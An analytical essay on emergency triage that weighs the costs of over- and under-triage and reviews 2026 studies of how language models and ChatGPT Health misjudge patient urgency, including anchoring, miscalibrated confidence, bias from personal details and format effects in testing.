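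Doctors also misjudge how likely an emergency is. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared doctors' decisions to test for a heart attack with an algorithm's risk estimates and with patients' outcomes. The doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. They seemed to rely on too simple a model of risk and to give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. More caution would not fix this, because doctors who tested more people would still choose the wrong ones. If a program estimates risk better than the doctor, the serious harm a missed emergency can cause is a reason to follow the program.

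People should decide how much more a missed emergency counts than a false alarm, because that is a value judgment. Harskamp and colleagues say that science cannot supply the acceptable ratio of referrals to missed cases, and they want people outside medicine to join the discussion. Yamin and colleagues add that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight could reasonably choose different ratios. But this doesn't by itself show that clinicians should decide each case, because a hospital could set its ratio once, after proper debate, and let a program use it to make the final decision for every patient.

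When a clinician and a program disagree about a possible emergency, wrongly accepting the more urgent answer usually does less harm than wrongly accepting the less urgent one. This is the reasoning behind rules that let software raise a patient's urgency but not lower it. The difference in harm doesn't by itself justify giving clinicians authority over each case, which needs a separate reason, such as information that the program lacks.

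### When the department is full

In a crowded department, a false alarm can harm other patients as well as the one who has it. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department* describes how over-triaged patients fill treatment places and keep sicker people in the waiting room. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, a study from Brazil, suggests that the effects of over-triage may be indirect but equally harmful.

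Suppose that giving the caller with chest pain the next bed has a one in five chance of delaying another patient with a true emergency, and that the delay does a fifth as much harm as a miss. If the harm from a miss is still 50, the expected harm to the other patient is 1/5 × 1/5 × 50 = 2. The harm from a false alarm rises from 1 to 3. The net harm from a miss is 48, because leaving the caller in the queue spares the other patient that delay. The threshold rises from 2% to 3/51, or about 6%, so the caller with a 5% risk no longer gets the bed first.

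Treating a miss as even more harmful does not bring the threshold back down to 2%, because the harm to the delayed patient grows in proportion. In this example the threshold cannot fall below 4% (a fifth of a fifth), however harmful a miss is, so a miss can effectively count for at most 24 times as much as a false alarm. That limit would be higher on a quiet night and lower after a major accident.

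Crowding itself appears to be deadly. *Point-of-care testing in the overcrowded emergency department* cites a study of three Australian hospitals that linked crowding to an estimated 120 deaths a year. How much of that harm comes from over-triage is unknown. *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding* lists admitted patients waiting for a ward bed among the main causes of crowding, and more accurate triage would not free those beds.

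Sivanathan and colleagues accept that tests of triage software should penalise over-triage too, since a program that refers everyone only replaces one crude rule with another. Most of the doctors surveyed by Harskamp and colleagues also wanted to limit both kinds of error, missing no more than 1% of atypical cases while making at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each one found. Harskamp and colleagues think clinical judgment alone cannot achieve both, because getting below 1% would mean referring almost everyone.

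Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, while a program that distinguishes the sick from the well more reliably can reduce both. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested three ways of using GPT-5.2 on 50 written scenarios. Two earlier methods under-triaged 10% and 18% of the cases and over-triaged 20% and 24%. The new method, which relies on external triage rules instead of the model's own knowledge, under-triaged one case (2%) and over-triaged none.

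## How models misjudge a patient's urgency

Experiments published in 2026 point to three weaknesses in LLMs. Early in a conversation, they stop using new information. Many are as confident in their most dangerous errors as in their correct answers, and they react to details unrelated to how ill the patient is. Written records are another problem because they leave out much of what a nurse can see, hear and smell.

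### Fixing on the opening complaint

Triage often depends on information that comes up late. The 57-year-old with the cough moved from level 3 to level 2 only when the nurse reached the vital signs. A program that assigned level 3 as soon as it processed the word "cough", and didn't revise it, would get this case wrong regardless of how much medical knowledge it contained.

Srirag and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing finished records with unfolding conversations. They used 425 records from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research database of emergency visits to a Boston hospital, and conversations that an LLM had written from such records. They stopped each conversation at five checkpoints and asked for an ESI level at each one. The first checkpoint came after four turns, enough to cover the chief complaint, and the others came after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns. Two emergency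 clinicians wrote another 50 conversations to check that the results did not depend on LLM-written dialogue.

The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, and two sizes each of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. In the main runs they answered without extended reasoning.

The measure of agreement was the quadratic form of weighted kappa, which counts each error by the square of its size. Placing a level 1 patient at level 3 counts four times as much as placing them at level 2, and placing them at level 5 counts 16 times as much. Kappa compares the total with what chance would produce if someone shuffled the model's answers among the patients:

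kappa = 1 − (squared error observed / squared error expected by chance)

A kappa of 0.70 therefore means that the model's squared errors added up to 30% of the total expected by chance, and a kappa of 0.30 means they added up to 70%.

| Model | Complete record | Simulated talk, first four turns | Simulated talk, all turns | Clinician-written talk, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.507 |
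| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.481 |
| Gemma 4 (larger) | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.629 |
| Gemma 4 (smaller) | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 3.5 (larger) | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.544 |
| Qwen 3.5 (smaller) | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.614 |

Every model agreed less with the recorded urgency level when given a simulated conversation than when given the record. As the models received more of the conversation, from the first checkpoint to the last, agreement fell significantly for the two Qwen models and did not change significantly for the other four. The models put most patients at level 2 or 3, and all of them under-triaged patients at level 1.

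In the last column of the table, three of the models scored about as well on conversations written by clinicians as they had on complete records. Some of the drop may therefore come from the machine-written dialogue, although the clinicians' conversations involved different patients, and with only 50 of them the margins of error are wide. The lack of improvement over the course of a conversation is the firmer finding, because it appeared in both sets.

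In a further test, each model could choose at every checkpoint whether to assign an urgency level or wait for more of the conversation. Three clinicians did the same with 50 of the simulated conversations. Most models assigned a level after a quarter or half of the remaining turns, while the clinicians tended to wait longer. Kappa at the point of decision was 0.295 for the best model (the larger Gemma), 0.280 for GPT-5.5 and 0.215 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943 for the three clinicians.

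The clinicians' scores show that the transcripts contained enough information to reach the recorded level. The scores are also suspiciously high, well above the usual agreement between two human raters, so the simulated patients were probably easier to classify than real ones. The three clinicians had only three months to two years of experience in emergency departments, and all of them became co-authors of the paper.

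Srirag and colleagues deleted and moved parts of the conversations to find out which parts the models relied on. Deleting the four opening turns lowered agreement (kappa) at the first checkpoint by up to 0.21, while deleting later parts barely changed it. When the researchers moved the opening turns to the end, agreement stayed low until those turns appeared and then recovered. Shuffling the exchanges also lowered agreement most at the first checkpoint.

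They conclude that the models anchor on the chief complaint, as other researchers have documented in physicians. Their figures only partly support this. By the end of the conversation, removing the opening had lowered no model's performance by more than 0.09, and had lowered three models' performance by about 0.02 or less, perhaps because the complaint is easy to infer from what follows. The tests clearly show that the later turns, which included medical history and vital signs, contributed almost nothing to the models' answers.

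This was not because the models failed to find the information. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs in the later turns, both picked out an average of 3.8 per simulated patient at level 1, against 1.8 at level 5. Yet the Gemma and Qwen models gave the correct level a lower probability as the simulated conversations went on, typically ending at between a half and a sixth of the starting value. The two tests covered different models, so they do not prove that any one model found a warning sign and then disregarded it.

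When allowed to reason before answering, all six models agreed less with the recorded level at the end of the simulated conversations. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement fell from 0.346 to 0.289 and GPT-5.5's from 0.332 to 0.309. Neither a prompt that made the model plan its answer step by step nor a majority vote over five attempts helped. In Benning and colleagues' study, by contrast, a step-by-step prompt gave the best results on finished records.

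Adding a second model to check the first would probably help little. The six models agreed with one another (a kappa of about 0.7 on the simulated conversations) far more than with the correct urgency levels, so a second model would often repeat the first one's mistake.

Newer models may do somewhat better. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and nine open models on simulated conversations from the same Boston database. After reading completed conversations, Claude Fable 5 had the highest kappa, at 0.517. GPT-5.6 scored 0.400, slightly below the best open model. Claude Fable 5 gave 41% of patients a less urgent level than the one on record, and GPT-5.6 gave 37% a less urgent level. These rates are not comparable with those from the Californian hospitals, because the study treated the nurse's own level as correct and its sample contained far more critically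 ill patients.

Zhu and colleagues also had the models interview a simulated patient themselves, asking up to ten questions. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, drew out 68% of the facts the patient could have reported, more than any other model, and Claude Fable 5 drew out 64%. But GLM-4.7-Flash did little better than chance at assigning urgency levels from a completed conversation, with a kappa of 0.052. Asking good questions and using the answers to judge urgency are evidently separate abilities, and a triage program would need both.

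Better models could plausibly overcome this weakness, since the information is in the text and clinicians can use it. Developers could train models on conversations that unfold one turn at a time. The results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 do not show whether these models have already overcome the weakness, because both assigned urgency levels only after the conversation ended.

### Confidence in the worst errors

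A hospital could tolerate a program's errors more easily if the program reliably flagged the cases it was likely to get wrong. The program could then handle the other cases and pass the flagged ones to a nurse without giving a recommendation. Many proposals for this practice, called abstention, depend on reliable flags.

Zhu and colleagues compared models' confidence in severe under-triage errors with their confidence in correct answers. Each model scored each of the five ESI levels, and the researchers took the highest score as the model's confidence. They defined severe under-triage as choosing level 4 or 5 for a patient whose recorded level was 1 or 2. Among the models that made at least ten such errors, most were on average at least as confident in them as in their correct answers.

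Suppose a program triages 1,000 patients and severely under-triages 20 of them. The hospital has a nurse review the 200 patients the program is least confident about. If the program's confidence is unrelated to its severe errors, the nurse will see about four of the 20, and the other 16 will go unreviewed. Reviewing half of all patients would catch about ten, but would use up much of the time the program was meant to save. If the program is more confident when it is severely wrong, either review will catch fewer.

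A cut-off can still improve average accuracy, as it did in the autonomous primary care system that Sivanathan and colleagues describe. But such an improvement could come entirely from avoiding minor disagreements. The hospital also needs to know what share of severe errors falls below the cut-off, which average accuracy does not show.

GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were exceptions to this pattern. Their average confidence was lower for severe errors than for correct answers, which is the best sign so far that newer models could remove the problem. But if the scores for the two groups overlap widely, a confidence cut-off would still miss many of the severe errors or send the nurse many correct answers to check.

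Risk models raise a similar concern. A cut-off on predicted risk depends on good calibration, and Ashour and colleagues list poor reporting of calibration among the main limitations of the studies they reviewed.

### Details that should not matter

Emergency records describe patients' lives as well as their illnesses. Philip Jarrett, Andrew Jamieson and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas studied how these personal details affect an LLM's priorities. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) explains that the team paired real emergency patients from Stanford Medicine and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Both patients in each pair had seemed equally ill on arrival, but only one later deteriorated. Three open-source models chose which patient should have priority. Given only clinical information, all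 three performed well above chance at picking the one who later deteriorated.

The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary and counted how often the model switched to the other patient. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that they ran 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. The rates varied considerably between models.

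Wording affected the result too. The team compared neutral phrases, such as "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", with stigmatizing ones, such as "17 visits in the past 12 months". The stigmatizing version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some pairs differed in medical facts as well as tone. A patient with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" is in a different medical situation from one with "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy", so the facts may explain part of the effect. That would be a strange response to them, because recent injection brings risks of overdose and infection.

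The researchers knew which patient had deteriorated, so their test shows that the answer changed for the worse, while most tests of bias show only that it changed. Frequent visitors may, on average, be less likely to deteriorate, which would make the label legitimate evidence. The experiment cannot rule this out, because the team deliberately added the label to patients who did get worse. Even so, such a weak statistical clue should rarely outweigh a patient's symptoms and vital signs.

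In one study, adding a patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm. But Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found biases in LLM triage across combinations of sex and race. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) varied 32 patient details that can stand in for a patient's background, and also found discriminatory behaviour.

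An audit of ten open models helps explain why such results conflict. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave the models 352 records of children's emergency visits and asked for an ESI level, then added one phrase about the child's circumstances and asked again. They instructed the models to ignore such information. The table shows how often a phrase changed the answer of one model, Qwen2.5-7B.

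| Added phrase | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and hospital stay | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| No emergency visits in past six months | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Several recent visits for similar complaints | 19.3% | 6.0% |

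Even an unremarkable phrase, such as one saying that the child spoke English, changed the urgency level for 19% of the children. The raw rate of change therefore overstates bias, and comparing paired phrases is more informative. By that comparison, signs of disadvantage mostly made this model more cautious, while reassuring details made it less so. Psychiatric history raised urgency here but lowered priority in the Dallas study. A record of several recent visits lowered urgency about as often as a record of none. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the patients in this audit were children and the model was assigning a level instead of choosing between two people. But they suggest that a hospital cannot assume whether a detail will raise or lower the urgency a given model assigns, so Jarrett recommends testing each tool against real patients' outcomes before use.

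Neither larger size nor medical training reliably made models more consistent. Across all the added phrases, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 16.0% of cases, compared with 40.8% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B and 41.2% for the medically trained MedGemma-27B-IT. Additional training on triage cases lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B to 5.3%, so developers can evidently reduce this weakness. However, neither the Dallas team nor Aljohani and colleagues tested the newest commercial models.

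Retraining did not fully remove the problem. A note that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend lowered the urgency the model assigned in 10.5% of cases, against 6.5% for a weekday daytime arrival. The retraining also used levels that nurses had assigned, so the model may have learned the nurses' disparities. The audit could miss these disparities because it compares each model's answers only with one another.

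The way a referring clinician describes a case can have a similar effect. In *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) varied the cues in 30 written cases while keeping the clinical facts the same. The models rated cases as less urgent when the referring clinician made dismissive remarks, but race, social status and language barriers had no detectable effect. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, is also sensitive to reassurance that plays down symptoms.

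### When the reviewer shares the bias

Human triage also has well-documented disparities, including the higher risk of under-triage for Black patients in the Californian hospitals. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites an analysis of matched cases in which African American patients received less urgent ratings and waited longer than Caucasian patients. It also cites research in which white medical students and residents who believed false claims about Black people's biology rated Black patients' pain lower. Aljohani and colleagues also list studies that found differences by sex, language and insurance status. UT Southwestern likens the models' treatment of frequent visitors to the way hospital staff treat patients they call "frequent flyers".

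This weakens the case for relying on a clinician's review. Suppose a program and a nurse each under-triage 10% of frequent visitors. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1% of these patients, and a nurse who assesses everyone separately could catch most of the program's mistakes. If the same label misleads both about the same patients, both will be wrong about 10%, and the nurse will catch none of the program's mistakes. A matching result from the program may even make the nurse more certain.

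Nurses and models can correct each other where their biases differ. The Dallas team found no consistent harm from stating a patient's race, while the urgency levels nurses assign do differ by race, so a program might be fairer in this respect. That advantage is limited if the record already reflects unequal treatment. A nurse who takes a patient's pain less seriously may write down a lower pain score, and a model that isn't given the patient's race will still use that score.

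### What the text leaves out

A triage nurse starts assessing a patient before measuring anything. The patient may be pale or sweating, using the neck muscles to breathe, or able to speak only a few words at a time. The patient's breath may also smell fruity, which can be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). An LLM that works from text gets this information only if someone writes it down.

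Models do respond when serious findings are written in the record. As a check on their audit, Aljohani and colleagues added such findings to the children's records. When they added that the child was blue and needed immediate help with breathing, Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency in 94.6% of cases, and the retrained version did so in every case. For severe breathing difficulty with low oxygen, the figures were 85.8% and 92.6%. These descriptions were unmistakable, and some named the treatment or gave an oxygen reading, so the results do not show how a model would respond to a vaguer note, such as that a child "looks unwell".

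A vague complaint widens the gap. Basu's *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (2026) argues that software can be good at finding the person at risk of a heart attack but fails the woman who says she is "just off". Her words give a model very little information, whereas a nurse can look at her.

Lee and colleagues found LLMs more robust than conventional machine learning when data were missing, but this does not help much when an omission leaves no gap in the record. A program can detect an empty blood pressure field and ask for the reading. It cannot tell from the record that a nurse noticed the patient's colour and did not mention it.

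Tests on written cases cannot measure this loss. The models that Cai and colleagues tested triaged 89% of urology cases correctly and generally recognised the emergencies, but whoever wrote those cases had already decided which findings mattered and put them into words. The three clinicians in the study by Srirag and colleagues also did very well from text alone, though their patients existed only as text, so there was nothing else to observe.

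Even a better language model cannot use information that nobody recorded. For now, a program at the triage desk depends on the nurse for much of its information, and a nurse who overlooks a sign will usually leave it out of the notes. Cameras and microphones could capture a patient's colour, breathing and voice, but models would have to become better at reasoning about images and sounds, and smell would need a different sensor.

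The nurse can see the patient, which is a good reason to let her raise the urgency when the patient looks worse than the record suggests. It is a weaker reason to let her lower the urgency, because a patient who needs prompt care can look well. The 72-year-old with the infected cat bite, who was taking steroids, might have looked well enough to wait.

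## When patients ask a chatbot whether to seek emergency care

A person at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no nurse to notice their colour or overrule the answer. If the chatbot advises waiting, they may not see a clinician until they get worse. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload medical records and connect wellness apps. OpenAI says it "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). This disclaimer may matter to regulators, but it does not stop people from asking whether to go to hospital.

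### A stress test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing the service two days after its launch and published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with test results, vital signs and examination findings as well. They gave the chatbot each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variations, covering every combination of the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether family or friends made light of the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses.

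For every prompt, the chatbot had to give a short explanation and then a single letter: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. It had to rely only on the information in the message and choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians had set the correct answers. Half of the vignettes were clear cases with one correct letter, and the other half were borderline cases in which either of two neighbouring letters was acceptable.

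In the clear cases, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than needed in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%), choosing option C each time. It also told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. It did much better on cases of intermediate urgency.

All 64 emergency responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. The chatbot correctly chose D in all 128 of the added responses, which lowered the share of emergencies it missed from 52% (33 of 64) to 17% (33 of 192). Neither percentage shows how often the service misses emergencies in ordinary use, because both depend on which scenarios the researchers wrote. The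 higher one may still be more relevant, since people with unmistakable symptoms are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot.

The two missed conditions were dangerous mainly because they were likely to worsen. The asthma patient, aged 36, had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the patient's peak flow (how fast someone can breathe out) was 320 against a personal best of 520, and carbon dioxide was building up in the blood. Together with low oxygen, these findings point to impending respiratory failure. The chatbot called the carbon dioxide level "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", but it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

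With ketoacidosis, the chatbot named the condition but still advised waiting, although even a mild case needs emergency treatment. All five errors occurred when the prompt included laboratory results. When given only symptoms and history, the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency room all 16 times. Several of the explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues reproduce describe the normal results, such as potassium, as reassuring. A nurse reading one of these explanations would probably notice that the advice did not fit the diagnosis, but a patient might notice only the reassurance. The chatbot's stated confidence would not have helped the patient spot the error, because it averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones.

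Remarks that made light of the symptoms had a significant effect only in borderline cases, where the chatbot departed from its baseline answer in 8 of 240 responses without such a remark (3.3%) and in 32 of 240 with one (13.3%). The remark therefore changed about one answer in ten. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), while the raw counts give about 4.5 (32/208 divided by 8/232). The published figure comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same scenario, which tends to produce a larger ratio. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 became less urgent and 19 more urgent. Only three of the 480 borderline responses fell below the lowest level of urgency that the physicians considered safe.

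OpenAI also designed the service to direct users at risk of suicide to a crisis line. In one scenario, a banner linking to the crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. The researchers then tested seven scenarios of suicidal thoughts, and the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), but the counts fit "erratic" better, which is still a serious flaw in a suicide safeguard. The banner appeared at similar rates whether the patient had a method in mind (16 of 96 responses) or not (25 of 128), and a single scenario accounted for nearly all the alerts in each group.

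### OpenAI's reply and a test of the format

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how the service works in practice. According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company said it built the tool for conversations in which users ask follow-up questions and add context. OpenAI also said it was limiting access while it improved safety, and told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that it continuously updates the model.

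A month after the study appeared, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) raised and tested a similar objection, that the original prompts resembled an exam more than a message from a patient. The researchers gave 17 scenarios to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sometimes with the exam-style instructions and sometimes as messages a patient might type. Accuracy was 63.6% with the instructions and 70.1% without them. All five models recognised ketoacidosis as an emergency in every trial. With the asthma attack described in a patient's words, correct answers rose from 12 of 25 to 20 of 25 when the researchers removed the exam format.

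They then varied the instructions one at a time, and only forcing the model to choose a letter made a large difference. The table below shows how often the model recommended emergency care. The first two columns come from that experiment, which kept the clinical content the same and changed only the form of the answer. The last two come from a smaller check that used one of the asthma messages Ramaswamy and colleagues had released.

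| Model | New asthma case, letter | New asthma case, free text | Original message, letter | Original message, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

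On the new case, having to pick a letter had a very large effect on three of the models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time in its own words but only four times in 25 when it had to pick a letter. On the original message, letting the models answer in their own words did not help any of them and made two less likely to recommend emergency care. Free text also made the recommendation less common on the original ketoacidosis message. Four of the five models chose the emergency room when they had to give a letter, but only three of ten free-text answers clearly recommended it, and the scorers disagreed about a fourth.

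These checks used one version of each message and only two free-text attempts per model, so they cannot establish that free text is worse, but they do show that the main result may not carry over to the disputed prompts. GPT-5.2, which did badly with the letter format on the new asthma case, chose emergency care in all 16 variations of both original messages with that same format. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis. Most of its errors came when family or friends had made light of the symptoms. It chose emergency care for ketoacidosis in one of eight attempts with such a remark and in all eight without it. ChatGPT Health had shown no such weakness in clear emergencies.

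The study has other limits, most of which Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. LLMs generated the scenarios and the patients' messages under one researcher's direction, and two LLMs scored the free-text answers. The ketoacidosis case also involved acute kidney injury, so it may have been easier to recognise than the early ketoacidosis in the original study. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where the researchers work, so they tested other models, including GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. According to the log kept by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of the smaller GPT-5-mini. Every test consisted of a single message, so the study did not test OpenAI's main defence, that the service works through conversation.

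The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. It is also doubtful that the error rates Ramaswamy and colleagues report are a minimum. They argue that the rates probably are, because real patients give less complete information than a vignette. But when Fraile Navarro and colleagues cut the asthma message down to the few words a patient might type, all five models recommended emergency care every time, even with the letter format. Shorter messages lowered accuracy across the 17 scenarios, but in this case they may have left out the details that made the attack look mild.

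But ChatGPT Health advised a delay in 28 of 32 responses to a dangerous asthma attack, and the letter format cannot easily explain all of them. The chatbot wrote its explanation before giving the letter, and in the published examples it described the patient's condition as reassuring or not immediately life-threatening. None of those explanations recommended emergency care that the letter then obscured. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that the answer format can produce apparent under-triage in some models, which is a good reason to distrust any single test of this kind. But the claim in their title, that format and not capability drives the failure, goes further than their results on the original prompts allow.

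### What people do with the advice

Researchers wrote the messages in both of these studies, but a real user has to decide what to tell the chatbot and how to interpret the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied both steps in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person in each situation should consider. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Some used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

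When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

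Bean and colleagues found that each model named a relevant condition at least 90% of the time when given the full scenario. In conversation with a participant, the models did so between 66% and 73% of the time, because they often lacked the information they needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with an incomplete description. In seven of those, the user supplied more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked.

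The second loss was larger. About half of the participants whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. A physician can narrow a list of possible diagnoses by examining the patient or ordering a test, which most people at home cannot do.

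The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and much better models have since replaced the ones they used. OpenAI made this point in its response, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). A newer model might ask better questions and state its main recommendation more plainly, which would address both losses. But Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will produce better results for their users. The participants were also acting, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to type much.

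Having another LLM play the patient is a cheaper way to test newer models, but it may overstate how well they would perform with real people. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. The same doubt applies to the simulated conversations that researchers have used to study how models handle evidence from nurse interviews.

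### Older tools with real patients

Some older symptom checkers have been studied with real patients. In October 2026, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues reported finding four prospective studies of triage tools that patients had used in ordinary primary care (*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*). All four were of tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. No study of an LLM or other machine-learning system met their criteria, but their database search ended in November 2025, before the launch of ChatGPT Health.

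Under-triage in the four studies ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and over-triage from 8% to 29%. Much of the spread is because the studies defined these errors differently. In Finland, researchers counted every patient whom the tool rated as less urgent than a nurse did, and found 17.2%. They still rated the tool's advice as safe for 97.6% of patients, because most of the differences were small. In Canada, researchers counted only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm, and found 2%. A Dutch study found 11%, but had a nurse's assessment for only 126 of its 4,456 respondents.

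These rates are shares of all patients, while the 52% is a share of emergencies alone, so the two are not directly comparable. Across all its clear cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 43 of 480 responses, or 9%, which is within the range of the older tools. Even this comparison is loose because the mix of patients differs, and it mainly shows that emergencies are a small share of the cases behind an overall rate. None of the four studies followed patients for long enough to measure harm directly.

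In an American study in the review, 53% of users whom a COVID-19 self-triage tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some of them may have been right to stay away, but even a correct warning does not guarantee that a patient will act on it.

### A correct warning in a Calgary hospital

On 8 January 2026, an ambulance took Ashleigh Ronald, who has type 1 diabetes, to Rockyview General Hospital in Calgary. Her insulin pump had failed that morning and her blood sugar was rising. CBC's *'Please don't let me die'* (2026) describes her visit, mainly from her own account. She arrived at about 1 p.m. and had initial blood tests, but waited hours for more comprehensive ones while her nausea and pain worsened. She asked ChatGPT, which told her she probably had diabetic ketoacidosis and should be on an intravenous drip. She pressed the nurses for one and got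 it at around 7 p.m. About an hour later, further tests confirmed moderate to severe ketoacidosis.

A single case cannot show how reliable ChatGPT is, and people who got a wrong answer from a chatbot in a waiting room have less reason to contact the media. The diagnosis was also fairly easy for anyone who knew about the pump. The hospital's problem may have been more a shortage of staff and beds than a failure to recognise the condition. Paul Parks, an emergency physician and president-elect of the Alberta Medical Association's emergency medicine section, told CBC that the province's hospitals had been at 110% of capacity, and that he and his colleagues had been begging for help for over a year.

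The nurses decided whether to act on ChatGPT's advice. It gave Ronald something specific to ask for, which the staff could check against her history and blood tests. They could have refused the request if the chatbot had been wrong.

The same program has a different role when patients use it at home, because a clinician may never review its advice. Advice to go to hospital can remain advisory even when the user is alone, because a triage nurse will make the next decision and can correct a mistake, although the patient will have made an unnecessary journey and lengthened the queue. Advice to stay at home becomes the final decision if the patient follows it, and only the patient is in a position to correct it if it is wrong.

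One could treat the user as the reviewer, and Ronald was well placed for that role. She had a diagnosed condition, knew that her pump had failed, and could judge whether the warning applied to her. The participants in the British experiment lacked that knowledge and could barely tell the chatbots' right suggestions from the wrong ones. Letting patients ignore advice is therefore a poor substitute for having it reviewed by someone who can assess it.

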